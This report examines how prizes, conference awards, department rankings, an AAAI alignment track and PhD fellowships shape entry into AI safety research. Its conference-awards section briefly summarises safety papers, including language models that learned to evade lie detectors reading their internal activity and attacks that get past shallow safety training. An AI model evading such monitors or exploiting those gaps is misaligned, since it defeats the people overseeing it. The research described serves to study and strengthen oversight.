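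Prizes also affect the people who don't win. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators and supports their research for several years. After an appointment, the investigator's earlier papers gain citations, an example of the Matthew effect. Agarwal and colleagues report a study in which related papers by scientists who were not appointed lost citations relative to comparison papers.

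This can happen even while prizewinning topics grow, because more people may enter a topic and then cite the winner instead of the winner's rivals. That would harm a field as small as AI safety. Suppose a prize goes to one of four competing approaches to making models honest. New students may crowd into that approach and ignore the other three, even if the committee found it hard to choose among the four.

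### Few leading prizes for computer scientists or young researchers

Agarwal and colleagues chose their 99 leading prizes from about 2,700. All were recognition prizes open to scientists worldwide, and each met at least one of four criteria: it appeared on several official lists, experts rated it highly, it went mostly to very highly cited researchers, or it had a popular Wikipedia page.

Computer science gets about 1.4 of these recognitions a year for every thousand academics at top American universities, compared with about five in physics. But it ranks tenth of 24 fields in recognitions per new American PhD, so it isn't neglected by that measure. None of the 99 prizes is specific to AI, although the Turing Award covers it.

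The shortage of prizes is clearer for young researchers. Only three of the 99 leading prizes target people early in their careers: the Fields Medal, the ICTP Ramanujan Prize and the Max Planck–Humboldt Research Award. The first two are for mathematicians. A PhD student in machine learning therefore has almost no leading prize to aim for in the next ten years, and a distant chance of a Turing Award is unlikely to affect their choice of thesis topic.

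A funder could create a new prize, and half of the 99 prizes date from 1980 or later. But a larger sum may not bring much more attention. Among prizes of the same age, 1% more money is associated with 0.08% more Wikipedia page views, so doubling the money would correspond to about 6% more views. The Fields Medal pays 15,000 Canadian dollars but ranks fifth in prestige. Agarwal and colleagues point out that existing studies examine established awards and don't measure the effect of creating a new one, which is what a funder of a safety prize would most want to know.

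New fields usually go a long time without a leading prize of their own. Until they have one, they depend on the prizes of older fields, which for safety research means machine learning.

### Awards from machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, each honour a few papers a year, and safety papers have been among them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues of whether weaker models could check stronger models' answers, won a Best Paper award at ICML in 2024. AIhub's *Congratulations to the ICML2024 award winners* (2024) also lists a paper on stealing part of a commercial language model, which is safety research only in the broad sense.

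*Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* was one of three Outstanding Papers at ICLR 2025. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets past those words can often get the rest.

In 2026 ICML, a mainstream machine-learning conference, gave an honourable mention to another alignment paper, by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and three co-authors (Alekh Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). They trained language models against lie detectors that read the models' internal activity, and some models learned to evade the detectors. They found that they could reduce the problem by penalising detected lies heavily and keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The award citation calls the talk of deception and honesty "somewhat anthropomorphic" but praises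 the work as highly useful for alignment.

No main-track award at the other conferences in 2025 and 2026 went to a paper mainly about alignment. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists six outstanding papers on other subjects. One of the seven winners at NeurIPS (2025) mentions long-term safety risks, but it is about how similar different language models' answers are. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) selected three papers in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, none of them on safety. Of the six main-track winners at NeurIPS (2026), the closest to alignment was a paper on a method for comparing how neural networks organise information, which was presented in an interpretability session.

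| Conference | Papers honoured | On alignment | Candidates | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 6 | 1 | 36 | 9 |
| ICML 2025 | 6 | 0 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 7 | 0 | – | 14 |
| ICLR 2026 | 3 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| ICML 2026 | 7 | 1 | 53 | 11 |
| NeurIPS 2026 (main track) | 6 | 0 | about 85 | programme chairs |

The table includes runners-up and honourable mentions but not position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Two of the 35 papers are about alignment. That doesn't show that judges dislike the subject. Even if alignment papers made up 10% of the serious candidates and judges ignored topic, there would be about a 31% chance of two or fewer appearing in the table.

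The judges are influential in machine learning. Andreas Krause chaired the ICML 2026 committee, whose members included Léon Bottou and Yoav Artzi, and the NeurIPS 2025 committee included members from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, MIT and Oxford. The announcements mention no prize money, so the reward is the honour. Nobody seems to have studied whether an award changed the winners' later careers, or whether other researchers moved into their topics.

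### Prizes for criticising safety research

ICML's awards for position papers have gone to critics of AI safety research. One of the two winners in 2025 was *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, by Sanchaita Hazra and two colleagues, who argued that the field focuses too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk, and overlooks what AI will do to people's jobs.

The 2026 winner was *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann. They argue that methods for stopping harmful output work just as well for censorship and manipulation. Their examples, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026), include Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's public efforts to steer the chatbot Grok's answers. Two track chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, read all the papers that area chairs had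 nominated and ranked them almost identically before conferring.

An award to a critique can still help make a subject respectable. Schuurmans and Zhu describe value alignment as "the primary tool we build to ensure AI does no harm", so they treat it as their own community's work rather than an outside movement's concern. The critics would also count as entrants to the topic under Jin and colleagues' method, since they published on it. But a student who sees these awards could reasonably conclude that judges value arguments about what is wrong with alignment research as much as the research itself. That impression would attract different people than an award for a new alignment method would.

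### A philosophy prize and three contests

The American Philosophical Association has a prize for early-career researchers who work on AI. Raphaël Millière, the 2025 winner, argued that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless can leave conflicts between those aims that bad actors could exploit, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*. The selection committee praised his "detailed knowledge about language model training". He was already an associate professor at Oxford with an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, so the prize can't have drawn him into the subject. It could make AI safety more attractive to other young philosophers, but it probably matters little to a machine-learning hiring committee.

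The safety community has also run contests. In November 2017, Paul Christiano, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize, offering $5,000 for the best new work on alignment. They received more than 40 entries in two months, raised the prize money to $15,000 and divided it among six winners. They had specified a subject but no particular problem, so the contest was only partly an inducement prize. Scott Garrabrant, who won first place, already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

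The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 set a specific problem, which was to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Its organisers, who included Ethan Perez, offered up to $250,000 in prizes. Eleven entries won third prizes, and nobody won the $100,000 grand prize. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, then offered $250,000 through SafeBench for new tests of AI safety, and chose eight winners in 2025.

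The number of entries shows that cash can produce submissions, but not how many entrants were new to safety or how many stayed. To find that out, the organisers would have needed to follow both winners and losers for several years.

### Do these awards resemble the prizes that preceded growth?

Conference awards honour recent work and belong to a single discipline, two of the three features associated with faster growth. They lack the third, prize money, but it had the weakest link with growth, so it is probably the least important of the three.

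They differ more in visibility. The prizes in Jin and colleagues' study were prominent enough for Wikipedia to list, and most winners already had a body of work. The three conferences honoured 19 technical papers in 2026, including three in a separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, so each award probably attracts much less attention. Whether any winning paper is about safety is also a matter of chance, so a student can't choose the field expecting regular recognition.

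A conference could reserve an award for safety, much as the AAAI conference does for AI for social impact. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 outstanding paper award winners* (2026) lists five general winners and two from a special track on that subject. A reserved award guarantees a subject some recognition every year, but it may carry less prestige because other researchers can suspect that the winner would have lost in open competition.

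By contrast, the safety contests offered money and a clear focus on safety, but their organisers had less standing in mainstream machine learning than a conference committee. A prize from inside the safety community can help its members see whose work is good, but may do little to persuade a sceptical thesis adviser.

Conferences could easily test whether their awards influence what researchers work on. Their committees already draw up shortlists, which in 2026 held 22 papers at ICML, 14 in the NeurIPS main track and five at ICLR. Of these 41 papers, 16 won awards and 25 narrowly missed. If the conferences shared these lists, researchers could compare how many people entered the winners' topics and the near misses' topics over the next few years. Kamath and colleagues admit that their selection was "inherently subjective". That would improve the comparison, because the more arbitrary the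 final choice, the less the two groups should differ in promise. Alignment papers are too rare among the winners to study alone, but several years of shortlists could show whether awards draw machine-learning researchers to any topic.

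## Do rankings and conference categories count safety work?

Few papers win awards, but every paper a professor publishes at a leading conference can raise their department's rank. CSRankings, a website created by the computer scientist Emery Berger, scores universities by their professors' papers at selective conferences. It has no category for safety, so it counts safety papers at those conferences under the conference's field, such as machine learning or security.

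### How CSRankings scores a department

The older *US News* ranking of computer science departments relies on a survey of department heads and directors of graduate studies. CSRankings counts papers instead. According to an undated copy of its *FAQ*, each paper is worth one point, divided equally among all the authors, wherever they work. A professor who is one of four authors therefore earns 0.25 points for the department. If the other three are students or company researchers, no department receives their shares. Papers shorter than six pages earn nothing.

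The site then combines the areas of computer science that the user has selected. If a₁ is the department's credit in the first area, a₂ its credit in the second, and so on up to n areas, then

score = [(a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (aₙ + 1)]^(1/n).

The score is a geometric mean of the area totals, with 1 added to each total so that a single empty area doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. Multiplying the totals instead of adding them keeps the largest areas from dominating the score. In 2024, for example, CSRankings data showed 9,364 papers at the three main machine-learning conferences and only 191 at the three main algorithms conferences.

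In July 2026, CSRankings had 27 areas, none of them for safety. Its machine-learning area covers NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and KDD, a data-mining conference. Many respected conferences are missing. For example, AISTATS, a well-regarded conference on AI and statistics, is unmarked in Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, which marks the conferences that CSRankings counts.

Suppose a department has 8 points in machine learning, 3 in security and 1 in algorithms, and a user selects those three areas. Its score is (9 × 4 × 2)^(1/3), or 4.16. A professor and three students then write a long paper on detecting when language models lie.

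| Where the paper appears | Credit | New score |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 0.25 in machine learning | 4.20 |
| USENIX Security | 0.25 in security | 4.25 |
| SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning | none | 4.16 |
| The Alignment Forum | none | 4.16 |

A NeurIPS paper on faster image classifiers would also have taken the department to 4.20, so the formula doesn't penalise safety as a topic. However, it does penalise the venues where much of the safety community has chosen to publish. It treats other unindexed venues the same way, and a paper in *Nature* also gets no credit because the database behind CSRankings doesn't index general science journals. The security paper adds more to the score than the NeurIPS paper because the department had less credit in security to begin with.

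### What a safety area would change

CSRankings adds an area only if at least 50 R1 universities (the most research-intensive American ones) have published at the area's top conferences in the past ten years. Those conferences must also be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact. Safety fits these rules badly because many of its best papers appear at the general machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. As those conferences accept more safety research, researchers have less reason to build the separate conferences that a safety area would need.

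If CSRankings added a safety area, departments would have a strong incentive to hire safety researchers. The department in the example would then have four areas, including safety, where it has no credit, and its score would be (9 × 4 × 2 × 1)^(1/4), or 2.91. One full point in safety would raise that to 3.46, a gain of 19%, while the same point in machine learning would raise it by less than 3%. With all 28 areas selected, the gains would shrink to about 2.5% and 0.4%, but the safety point would still add more than six times as much. This advantage would shrink as the department published more on safety.

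### Rankings and lists made for safety

CSRankings is mainly for prospective graduate students. They can select machine learning alone to see which universities publish the most in it, but they can't use the site to find out which ones have researchers working on alignment.

In *2020 World University Ranking*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, ranked ten universities on AI safety, with Oxford first, Berkeley second and Cambridge third (Yampolskiy, 2020). He considered perceived reputation, the number, quality and impact of papers, Google search rankings, Google Scholar listings under "AI Safety", and how many scholars worked on the subject full time. He gave no weights or scores, so nobody can recompute the ranking, and he described it as based solely on "his biased opinion". He left out his own university to reduce that bias. The page shows 256 reads,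 which suggests that few students saw it.

Someone later asked on an effective altruism forum whether there was an implicit ranking of places to do a safety PhD. A reply suggested asking instead which professors and research groups were good to work with. That is a better question, because a university's standing in such a small field can depend on one person.

80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* takes that approach. It lists 58 people by research area, without ranking them, including 13 under truthful and honest AI and 11 under interpretability. Five are listed at Berkeley, four at Oxford and three at MIT, which isn't in Yampolskiy's top ten. Chalmers and Pennsylvania are in that top ten but have nobody on the list. Cambridge's only entry is David Krueger. His move to Montreal would leave Cambridge with nobody on the list, though it would barely affect the university's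 rank in machine learning as a whole.

Some of the supervisors are also well regarded in mainstream machine learning. Andreas Krause and Yoav Artzi, for example, both served on the ICML 2026 awards committee. A student could work on safety with either of them without giving up a conventional reputation. 80,000 Hours gives no figures with the list on how many students have used it or found a supervisor through it.

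Another forum analysis used university rankings to look for places where a safety researcher should try to become a professor. It plotted universities' computer science rankings against their overall and mathematics rankings to find rich universities with strong mathematicians and a weak computer science department. A safety professor might gain more influence there than as one of many stars at Stanford.

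Commenters reasonably objected that weaker departments attract weaker PhD students, and that even the average Berkeley or MIT graduate would struggle to get a professorship at a top-25 department. Another commenter thought safety professors did most of their good by mentoring students who were already interested, and had heard that most of Krueger's Cambridge group had gone there to work with him. If so, a well-known safety professor can attract students whatever the department's rank, but those students had already chosen the field.

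### Do people respond to rankings?

In *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that he knows people who moved their families across the United States over a two-point difference in the *US News* rankings. He thinks academics shape their careers and publications to suit such measures because it is rational. His evidence is anecdotal, but research on other parts of higher education suggests the same.

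*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, found that schools changed their behaviour to suit the *US News* ranking formula. For instance, schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes that the formula ignored. The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling, because applicants and employers treated small differences in rank as differences in quality, and higher-ranked schools then got better students.

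Applicants' responses depend on how a ranking presents its information. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith, 2013) studied applications to American colleges that *US News* ranked. Rising one place brought a college about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications, even though readers had the quality data and the method to work out the rank themselves.

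That result is relevant to the 80,000 Hours list, which is unranked. The list can help a student who already wants a safety supervisor, but it probably does little to make a safety group look prestigious to an undecided student or to that student's current professors.

The law-school findings apply only partly to CSRankings. Law applicants mostly looked at one ranking of whole schools, whereas PhD applicants are also choosing an adviser and can change the order of CSRankings by selecting different areas. CSRankings may also add little to the pressure on professors, who already need papers at top conferences for promotion and would prefer NeurIPS to a forum even if CSRankings didn't exist.

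None of this research followed machine-learning students choosing between safety and capabilities, so a funder can't use it to estimate how many would switch to safety if it had its own ranking. CSRankings might help to find out, since in 2026 it was inviting randomly selected visitors to take a five-minute survey for a scientific study.

### Categories at the main conferences

Conferences sort submissions by topic, partly to find suitable reviewers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics, including AI for sustainability and AI for "creatives", but none names safety or alignment. The nearest heading is "Socio-technical aspects of AI", though an interpretability paper would fit better under deep learning. Authors may also submit work outside the listed topics.

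ICLR is more explicit, and its 2026 categories included "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". This category is broad enough to include a paper proposing a way to train a shared model on several organisations' private data, so the number of papers in it would be a poor measure of interest in alignment.

Sorting papers by content has the opposite problem, because one paper can belong to several topics. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) put 953 of the conference's posters under safety, alignment or jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), but many of these also appear under its other headings. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions, up from 3,704 of 11,603 the year before, so the number of safety papers could have risen by more than 40% without any increase in their share.

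### The alignment track at AAAI

AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, went further and created a special track on alignment for its 2025 conference. The track's stated goal is to persuade researchers that alignment problems are as fundamental as questions about capabilities. An organisation that mainstream researchers already respect is thus openly trying to raise the field's standing.

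The track has its own review criteria, which for the 2026 conference included whether a paper addressed a central problem in making AI safe and whether it engaged with earlier alignment research (AAAI, 2025). AAAI would not transfer papers between this track and the main one, so authors had to choose between them, and submitting to this track meant publicly calling their work alignment research.

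AAAI (2025) published 66 papers in the alignment track's first year, compared with the 3,032 accepted papers that Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview* records for the conference. dblp, a public database of computer science papers, lists 106 papers for the track's second year (*40th AAAI 2026*, 2026), a rise of 61%. Over the same period, the number of main-track papers under review nearly doubled to about 23,000, according to AAAI (2026). The alignment track may therefore have grown more slowly than the rest of the conference, although accepted papers and papers under review aren't directly comparable.

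AAAI's introduction to the proceedings gives submission numbers only for the main track, so readers can't tell from it which track was harder to get into. A hiring committee that thought the alignment track was easier could discount its papers, even though they appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers.

The contents are mixed. The 2025 papers included work by Stuart Russell and others on whether an AI system would let a person switch it off when each knows things the other doesn't, and a study of classroom questions written with AI help. The 2026 papers included work on how people can supervise AI systems whose mistakes are hard to spot, a test of Chinese essay writing, and a system for explaining melanoma diagnoses.

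The melanoma researchers evidently didn't think the word "alignment" would hurt their paper, which students who kept quiet about AI risk in 2013 could not have assumed. But the researchers may have just expected less competition in the alignment track, and appearing there doesn't make a paper on skin cancer alignment research.

The track will continue at the 2027 conference in Montréal. The new call (AAAI, 2026) has 22 keywords, up from 12, and replaces the topic of superintelligence with AI that improves itself or automates AI research. It also adds a criterion that rewards datasets, measurements and tools. That should suit mainstream researchers, many of whom already build such things.

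The paper counts don't show whether the track recruited anyone. Some of the 106 papers would have gone to the main track or another conference without it. dblp also records authors' earlier papers, so a researcher could check how many of the track's authors had never published on alignment before, and how many of those later published on it again.

### A journal for work that conferences don't suit

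Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay's planned alignment journal is meant for research that fits poorly in all these venues. *An alignment journal features and policies* argues that workshops filter papers poorly and don't provide formal publications that help a career. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get close attention from experts. *An alignment journal coming soon* proposes to pay reviewers, credit them for their reviews and have them write a summary of each paper.

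Credited reviews could give a junior researcher something to put on a CV besides papers. The journal also has links to well-known people, and *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope* profiles Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training language models from human feedback. But a new journal has no record of selectivity for a hiring committee to judge, and its papers would not add to a department's score on CSRankings, which counts conference papers.

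## What did fellowships for top PhD students achieve?

PhD students have less to lose by changing topic than established researchers do, so a funder who wants to move talent towards safety has good reason to start with them. The clearest attempt was the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded to 41 students between 2018 and 2022, at a cost of about $9 million. Staff looked for students who were already strong by mainstream machine-learning standards and let them choose what to work on.

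### How the Open Phil AI Fellowship worked

Each fellow received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees through the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Students working on any AI topic in any country could apply. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, also invited students who already had funding to apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them, so the fellowship was meant to offer more than money.

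Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of research. It also wanted to build a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, explained the reasoning in a talk the year before the first awards (Dewey, 2017). He argued that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills for alignment research, but that a new field has a chicken-and-egg problem. It needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Until then, Open Philanthropy had mostly supported students through grants to their professors. A fellowship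 would let it find skilled students directly and get them thinking about alignment early in their careers. Dewey thought this was among the best ways to prepare even if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and he described the fellowship as an experiment.

Fellows did not have to work on alignment in return for the funding. The programme's topic page suggested three areas: teaching AI systems what people want, making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how they work inside. But Open Philanthropy also encouraged other topics, because it wanted excellent researchers to "think through for themselves" what was most valuable. The NIH grants that Myers studied paid scientists to work on a named subject, whereas Open Philanthropy hoped to persuade fellows to choose alignment. Fellows who were not persuaded could take the money and continue their existing research.

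Many observers seem to have assumed that the fellows already worked on AI safety. In an online discussion, one person compared them with other groups of "early-career AI safety researchers". Catherine Olsson, who worked on the programme, replied that the fellows were "mostly not" that. The other person correctly answered that the justification for funding them must then be quite different. If most fellows didn't start out in safety, the programme could succeed only by changing what they worked on, or by making safety a normal subject among the people around them.

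### The five classes

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost | Profiles mentioning safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1.2 million | 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2.3 million | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2.3 million | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.0 or $1.3 million | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1.8 million | 8 |

Official figures for the 2021 class disagree. The text of Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists four fellows and about $1.0 million, but the page profiles five people. Good Ventures, which funded much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists five fellows and about $1.3 million. The averages are similar, at about $250,000 and $260,000 per fellow. The likeliest explanation is that a fifth student joined late and somebody added the profile without updating the figures, so five fellows and about $1.3 million is probably right.

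The two funders also give different costs for 2018, even though the number of fellows that year isn't in doubt. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000, and Open Philanthropy gives $1,245,000. All these sums were estimates that depended on future tuition fees and exchange rates.

On these figures, Open Philanthropy spent an average of about $220,000 per fellow over the whole award, which is less than one year's pay at the bottom of OpenAI's advertised range for safety researchers.

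The fellowship accepted about 4–5% of applicants in its first two years and about 1.3% in 2021, so an employer could reasonably treat it as a signal of ability. The number of applicants is weaker evidence of interest in safety, because a generous award open to every AI topic will attract many students who mainly need funding.

The fellows also gave the programme prestige. When Noam Brown joined the first class, he had already helped create Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project and had won a best-paper award at the conference now called NeurIPS. Two of the 2019 fellows, Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, had won best-paper awards at ICML. Later applicants could see that the fellowship went to people whom mainstream machine-learning researchers admired. Creating that impression would have been much harder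 if the programme had chosen students for their commitment to safety.

Of the 41 fellows, 23 were at Berkeley or Stanford. If peers influence each other's choice of topic, admired students in one building could have had more effect than the same number scattered across 20 universities. This concentration also left most departments without a fellow.

### How many already worked on safety?

The last column of the table compares Olsson's statement with the profiles Open Philanthropy published when it announced each class. It shows the number of fellows whose profile described their research in terms of making AI safe or aligning it with people. Only 5 of 30 fellows in the first four classes met this test, compared with 8 of 11 in 2022.

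The rule is crude. It excludes Ethan Perez, whose profile described training systems to answer questions that people can't answer, and Adam Gleave, who was studying how AI systems learn what people value. It includes a student who wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which may not be about safety. A looser rule that also accepts the words "reliable", "robust" and "interpretable" raises the total from 13 to 25 of 41 fellows, made up of 14 of the first 30 and all 11 in 2022.

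The early classes included people whose research leaned towards AI capabilities. Aidan Gomez's profile in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* mentions scaling neural networks "towards trillions of parameters". Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, was working on cheaper ways to produce state-of-the-art models. Open Philanthropy knew this when it chose them, so it can't have seen the award simply as payment for safety work.

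By 2022 the programme was mostly funding students who had already chosen alignment. Part of the change came from Open Philanthropy's co-funding with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* identifies five fellows whose costs the two funders split equally, and all five had profiles about alignment or safety. But so did three of the other six, compared with one in six of the earlier fellows. The selectors may have changed their preferences, or alignment may have become popular enough among strong students that the funder no longer had to look for people who might be persuaded. The second explanation would be good news for the field, but it would also mean that a fellowship had less to achieve.

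### Where did the fellows go?

A useful count of careers would group people by whether their current work mainly aims to make AI safer, make it more capable, or do something else. Nine fellows are fairly easy to classify this way.

Five fellows have gone into safety. Gleave founded FAR.AI, Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Perez went on to do safety research at Anthropic. Raghunathan, from the 2018 class, is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on making the most advanced models robust and safe. Zhijing Jin, from the 2022 class, is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto whose lab publishes on safety.

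Two fellows have worked mainly on capabilities. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Brown joined OpenAI and helped develop its reasoning models.

The remaining two fit best under other research, though neither fits well. Bosch's *Our People* lists Felix Berkenkamp as a research scientist whose interests include letting systems learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous, which is safety in the broad sense. Maddison says in *Chris J. Maddison* that he wants to build AI for medicine and biology. But *Chris J. Maddison — Biography* lists a research post at DeepMind as well as his professorship at Toronto, so a rule based on employers would probably count him under capabilities.

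That leaves 32 fellows uncoded, and famous people are the easiest to trace, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate the programme's success rate. But none of the nine clearly changed direction. Hendrycks was already trying to work out what safe AI requires when he won the award. Raghunathan was already studying how to make systems reliable under attack, Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD, and Jin's profile was already about alignment. Gomez was already scaling up models, and Brown was building systems that could reason strategically.

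A fellowship could have helped all of them without changing what they worked on. Hendrycks, for instance, might have moved faster with his own funding. But if the other 32 are similar, the programme mostly supported people along paths they had already taken, which was the effect that mattered least to Dewey's argument.

Coding all 41 fellows would not show how many entered safety because of the award either. The selectors chose people for talent and for interest in AI's long-term effects, and such people might well have entered safety anyway. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants whom Open Philanthropy only just rejected. If the programme moved one fellow in ten into safety, each of those careers cost about $2.2 million, compared with about $440,000 if it moved half of them.

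### Evidence from a much older fellowship

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a similar award for decades, the Graduate Research Fellowship, which also supports strong students and lets them choose their own research. In *Early Career Achievements of National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Applicants* (1993), Gretchen Chapman and Clark McCauley compared winners with unsuccessful applicants whom reviewers had put in the same quality group. Winners were slightly more likely to finish a PhD. The award had no reliable effect on whether they became professors or later won research grants.

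That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that money and an honour will transform the career of a student who is already doing well. It makes sense, because a student whom reviewers rate that highly can usually find another way to pay for a PhD. But the NSF doesn't bring its fellows together to discuss a particular problem, whereas Open Philanthropy planned to. The study also didn't measure whether winners changed research topic, so it provides little evidence about whether a fellowship can persuade students to do so.

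A fellowship can also give a student more freedom to choose a thesis topic, which those outcomes would miss. Students who live on a professor's grant usually have to work on whatever the grant is for. A student with a fellowship costs the professor little, so a sceptical adviser may be more willing to allow an unfashionable thesis. If this happened often, some Open Phil fellows should have written safety theses under advisers who had never supervised one. A researcher could check that from the theses and the advisers' publications.

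### Why did the programme end?

The 2022 class is the latest in Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The funder doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the fellowship stopped, but there are some clues. Dewey was an investigator for each of the first four classes, and he had left his role as programme officer by the time Open Philanthropy gave him $175,000 for an alignment project and for writing to help junior researchers. The 2022 announcement names no investigator, gives no number of applicants, and omits the plan for regular gatherings that appeared in all four earlier announcements.

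So the programme may simply have lost the people who cared most about running it, but the evidence would look much the same if Open Philanthropy had deliberately changed its strategy. The Future of Life Institute had also begun to fund similar students, which gave Open Philanthropy less reason to continue.

### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They pay almost the same as the Open Phil programme: five years of tuition and fees, $10,000 for research costs, and $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities. The topic is much narrower. Fellows must work on "AI existential safety", meaning research on how AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and on how to prevent that. Under the rules in the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*,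 making self-driving cars safer or AI more competent in general doesn't count by itself.

The institute lists eight winners in 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. It will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has given no date for the programme's return. It credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact" and lists 15 papers, but 11 come from Jin's laboratory, so the list offers little evidence about the other 14 fellows.

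New fellows must also agree to donate half their gross pay to charity, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they join a company racing to build human-level AI within two years of finishing the fellowship. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It believes that taking a job at such a company, even on its safety team, is bad for humanity unless the company pushes for strong, binding regulation.

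A fellow who took an alignment job at Anthropic for $350,000, the bottom of the range it advertised in March 2026, would keep $175,000 before tax and equity. That is still far more than a typical postdoc earns, so the pledge doesn't make a university post pay better than a company job. But it may put off the many strong students who hope to join a company's safety team. Other funders would count such a job as a success, while the Future of Life Institute would count it as a failure, so a single table of alumni careers could not show success by both standards.

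### The Cooperative AI fellowships

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems cooperate, or collude, with each other and with people. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 fellows for its second class from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. The foundation judged applicants on the likely impact of their proposed research, academic excellence and commitment to the subject.

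In its first round of PhD fellowships, the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition where necessary, for as long as the student stayed in the PhD and kept working on cooperative AI. In the second round, it limited support to three years and paid living costs only for "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, so there can be only two or three of them. The other fellows get budgets for conferences and computing, travel to events, publicity, and contact with the foundation's researchers.

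The Cooperative AI Foundation thus offers most fellows a title and a community but no salary. This is a cheaper way to create prestige than Open Philanthropy's, and it could be a better test of whether prestige attracts students, because they have little financial reason to accept. But fellows must keep working on cooperative AI to keep the foundation's support, so it will mainly retain people who already want to do that work.

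Three of the 14 new fellows mention MATS in their profiles, and a fourth already has an NSF fellowship, so their later success will be hard to attribute to any one programme.

### Should a safety fellowship require a supportive adviser?

The Buterin programme has required students to have an adviser who confirms that they will support the student's work on existential safety. One critic on a forum called this rule extremely reasonable but thought it would screen out the most original research.

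The critic argued that professors have an incentive to promise support they don't mean, because a fellowship brings them a student at no cost. He guessed that one or two of the dozen or so professors he knew something about in the institute's own network would happily supervise a student who was really exploring. He also objected to the request for a technical specification of the proposed research, because if nobody yet knows how to approach the central problems of alignment, a student who can specify a project in advance is probably working on something else. He wanted funders to tell students plainly that journals, conferences and professors can't judge success on these problems.

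These numbers are one person's impression, and he said he could be wrong. But the worry about incentives seems sound, because an adviser gives up nothing by making a promise, and the programme checked progress through a report of about one page a year.

One reason for the rule is that students without such an adviser may be discouraged from working on safety. David Krueger recalls professors telling students that alignment was a waste of time. A student who learns in the second year that their adviser thinks this has to change topic, change adviser or leave. With a written promise, they at least discuss it before the PhD begins. Supervision is also much of what a PhD provides. Advisers have their own reasons for wanting their students to publish recognised work and find good jobs, and a student who learns to write conference papers can make the case for safety to people outside the field.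 In reply to the same critic, another funder doubted that giving stipends to talented young people would achieve much without mentors and useful feedback.

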